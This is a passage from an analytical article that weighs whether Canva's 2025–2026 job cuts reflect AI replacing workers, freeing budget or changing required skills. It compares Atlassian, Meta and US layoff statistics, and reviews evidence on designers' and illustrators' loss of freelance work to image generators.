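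A worker laid off because of a tight budget can probably find work elsewhere with the same skills, but if AI now does her work well, other employers may not need her either. A company can also cut jobs because it has lost customers to an AI competitor. That is an ordinary loss of business, and it can happen even if AI does none of the company's own work.

Canva's statements best support the skills route. In a passage that The Information quoted, Perkins wrote that the company was making sure teams had "the right mix of skills and experience for the chapter ahead". She also wrote that it was "reducing subspecialisation". Obrecht had already said that Canva was grading its engineers' skill with AI. But Perkins didn't say which skills Canva lacked, and a company that had never used AI might also want fewer narrow specialists.

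The evidence for the budget route is indirect. Canva told investors in August that AI costs had held back its growth, but Perkins didn't say that it was cutting staff to pay for AI. If half of the affected staff left and each had cost US$150,000 a year, Canva would still save about US$95 million a year once severance payments ended, roughly a third of the amount it cut from its revenue forecast.

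The quoted parts of Perkins's note give no evidence that AI replaced the staff who were cut. Obrecht's comparison with the much smaller Anthropic comes closest to suggesting it. He may have believed that AI would let Canva do more with fewer people, but that doesn't show AI was already doing the work of those who left in November. Perkins's silence doesn't rule out replacement either, because Canva sells AI tools to people who worry about their own jobs and would have good reason not to say that the tools had replaced its staff.

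### The technical writers and the "first" job cuts

Canva's clearest case of AI affecting jobs came in March 2025, when it made ten of its 12 technical writers redundant. Employees anonymously told the Australian Financial Review that the company had earlier assured them its growing use of AI would not lead to layoffs, according to Startup Daily's *Generating your AI grave?* (2025).

Canva didn't tell staff that AI was the reason for the cuts. It said engineers were taking "greater ownership of documentation" with the help of "new tools", and Startup Daily asked whether those tools used AI. City AM's *Canva’s AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate* says more directly that Canva is using AI to let developers write and maintain the content themselves. It adds that Canva never presented the cuts as a way to save money.

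The cuts look like a mixture of AI replacing workers and changing the skills that the remaining jobs require. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour explaining a new feature to a writer, who then spent a day on the guide. With AI, the engineer might produce a draft in a few minutes and spend an hour correcting it. AI has done much of the writing, but the engineer now has to judge whether the guide is clear, which used to be the writer's job. Canva could show how well this worked by publishing how much time engineers spend on documentation and how often readers still have to ask for help.

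Canva's earlier layoffs of technical writers also weaken the claim, by The Information and others, that the November job cuts were its first. ChannelNews' *Canva Lays Off Technical Writers Amid AI Push* had already called the writers' departure Canva's "first known round of redundancies".

The earlier cuts were far smaller. Ten people were about 0.2% of a workforce of just over 5,000, and the finance cuts that Information Age mentions would bring the total to a little over 40. The November round was Canva's first company-wide one and the first large enough to change how the whole business works. But describing it simply as Canva's first cuts leaves out the only group whose work Canva openly handed to other staff with new tools.

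### How other companies explain their cuts

Atlassian, another Sydney software company, was more open about AI when it cut about 1,600 jobs, or 10% of its staff, in March 2026. In a note to employees, Atlassian (2026) said it was making the cuts to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales". AI therefore affected jobs through the budget, although some of the money was for salespeople. Atlassian rejected the idea that "AI replaces people", but said it would be "disingenuous to pretend" that AI didn't change the skills it needed or the number of roles in some areas.

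Atlassian was also in a different position from Canva. Its cloud revenue had grown by more than 25% in the previous quarter, and growth was speeding up. A company can therefore cut jobs because of AI while its sales are strong, which is one reason not to assume that layoffs mean customers are leaving.

Critics suspect that some companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs, which they call "AI-washing". A company that hired too many people, or whose products aren't selling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. In *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI*, Logothetis quotes Umar Ruhi, a professor of digital transformation at the University of Ottawa, who considers Meta's layoffs a mix of AI-washing and real restructuring around AI. Meta was cutting 10% of its workforce while investing heavily in AI infrastructure, so AI could have been a real reason for the cuts even if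 it took over none of the laid-off employees' work.

The accusation doesn't fit Canva very well, because Perkins didn't blame AI. If anything, Canva may have said less about AI than it could have.

### What the American layoff figures measure

The most quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reasons given. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November, or 28% of that month's total. They cited it for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of the year, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

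AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21% over that period, partly because other layoffs fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 total cuts through November, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. A 92% drop in government cuts accounts for more than half of that fall. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12% of the total.

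The monthly figures are also very uneven. Employers blamed AI for about 8,700 cuts in August, September and October combined, and for more than twice that many in November. One company may explain much of the jump. Procter & Gamble, based in Cincinnati, Ohio, said in November that it would shrink its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI as one reason. That month, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier.

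If Procter & Gamble accounts for most of those cuts and Challenger filed them all under AI, a single plan could make up more than half of November's AI total. The company has until 2030 to carry out the plan, so few of those people had lost their jobs by the end of the month. Challenger executive Andy Challenger thought the important change was that a wider range of companies cited AI. Insurers announced a record 5,711 cuts in November, and Allstate named AI as a factor, so the spread beyond technology companies doesn't depend on Procter & Gamble alone.

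Challenger doesn't check whether the reasons companies give for job cuts are true. Its count of AI job cuts can be too high when a company blames AI for ordinary cost cutting, and too low when a company doesn't mention AI's role. If an American company made the same announcement as Canva, Challenger probably wouldn't list the cuts under AI. The count also excludes jobs that a company decides not to fill, even though a hiring freeze is often the easiest way to shrink a team as AI improves.

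In October, before the November jump, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, rejected the idea that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. "Simply put, we are not seeing that in the labor data," she said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

An effect of this size could easily go unnoticed in national data. Employers cited AI in an average of about 13,000 cuts a month in 2026, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has in recent years counted well over a million layoffs and dismissals in a typical month. Even if all the employers' claims were true, AI would account for only about 1% of the total. Magrini's evidence is therefore good reason to doubt mass replacement across the economy, but it can't show whether AI is reducing jobs in a small occupation or at one software company.

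The same article suggests a useful test of whether a company can name the work AI will change or the skills it wants to build. If it can't, the plan looks like ordinary cost cutting. Canva's treatment of its technical writers passes fairly well, since the company named the work, the people taking it over and, loosely, the tools. In its November announcement, Canva named teams and layers of management, but not the work AI would change.

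Canva could settle most of this by publishing how many people left each department and job, and whom it hired over the following year. If it hired similar numbers of people with different skills, the skills route would be the best explanation. If a smaller staff released as much as before, that would suggest AI had replaced workers, especially in teams that used it heavily. To test the budget route, outsiders would need to know whether Canva's spending on AI rose by about as much as its wage bill fell.

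### Evidence on designers and illustrators

Official employment figures do not show a collapse in graphic design, although they are slow to reflect change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 266,000 graphic design jobs in 2024. In 2025 it projected that the number would grow by about 2%, or around 5,000 jobs, by 2034, slightly slower than the rate for all occupations. That projection predates the big improvement in image models in April 2026.

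Employment figures can also hide a serious loss of income among freelancers. Suppose a self-employed illustrator had ten commissions a month in 2022 and has four now. Her income may have fallen by more than half, but she still counts as employed. The number of illustrators would fall only when she and others like her quit the work.

Employers were more pessimistic than the official forecast. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 companies that together employed over 14 million people. Graphic designers fell just outside the ten occupations these companies expected to shrink fastest by 2030. Two years earlier, employers surveyed for the previous edition had expected moderate growth in graphic design jobs. The survey records what large employers expected, not what they did, and it leaves out the small businesses that give many freelancers their work.

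Studies of freelance platforms come closer to measuring what clients do. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, analysed about 1.4 million job posts from a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. It compared types of work that AI could do with types that depended more on manual skills. After image generators became available, posts for image creation fell by 17% relative to the comparison group.

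Hui, Reshef and Zhou tracked individual freelancers for *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* and found that those in the occupations most exposed to image generators got fewer jobs and earned less after the tools came out. A strong record of past work gave them no clear protection, which counts against the idea that AI takes work only from mediocre designers.

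Both studies cover a period when image generators were much less capable. The effect could be larger today, or designers could have moved into work that AI does badly. Platforms also attract many small, one-off jobs from clients who care a lot about price, so a 17% fall there doesn't mean that a packaging designer with regular clients lost 17% of her work.

Illustrators were already reporting losses in January 2024, when the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members and received about 800 replies. Of the illustrators who answered, 26% said they had lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work were probably more likely to reply, and illustrators often can't tell why a client stopped hiring them. But the survey covers people the platform studies mostly miss, such as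 book illustrators.

This evidence makes it likely that some freelancers had lost work to image generators by early 2024. It doesn't show how large the loss is in 2026, or whether designers with permanent jobs have lost work too.

### Why Canva is a poor guide to designers' work

The early losses on freelance platforms came while Canva was growing quickly. Canva's growth is therefore not a sign of how much work freelancers have, and its job cuts do not show that they are short of work now.

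Demand for Canva and demand for designers can move in opposite directions because Canva has always sold a way to manage without a designer. A restaurant owner might have paid a designer US$300 for a menu in 2012, then subscribed to Canva by 2018 to make it herself. If she cancels that subscription in 2026 and asks ChatGPT for the menu instead, Canva loses a customer, but the designer had already lost that work years earlier.

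Much of the work that Canva could lose to chatbots is probably of this kind. The greater risk to designers is that clients who still hire them will switch to AI. If a publisher that used to commission its book covers starts generating them with AI, the illustrator loses the fee whether the publisher uses a chatbot or Canva, though Canva may gain a subscriber if the publisher chooses its tools.

Cheaper design can also hurt both Canva and designers. A small company might use a chatbot for the social media posts it once made in Canva and for the yearly brochure it once hired a freelancer to design. Or designers could benefit while Canva struggles, if so many businesses use similar AI pictures that some start paying for work that looks different. Canva's job cuts are compatible with all of these outcomes, so we can't tell from the cuts which one is happening.

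Any claim about designers' losses therefore needs its own evidence. Tax records would be most useful, because they could show what self-employed designers earned before and after April 2026, including those who kept working for less. Researchers would need to compare these designers with similar freelancers whose work AI affects less, since a weak economy also reduces commissions.

A new platform study covering 2025 and 2026 would show whether the early fall in image work continued, levelled off or reversed. It should report quick jobs such as flyers separately from work such as packaging and brand design, because an average could hide differences between them. Researchers could also ask a random sample of small businesses who made their latest poster and who made their last one before AI image tools arrived. The loss would fall mainly on Canva if most of the AI posters replaced ones that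 the owners had made in Canva, and on designers if they replaced commissions.
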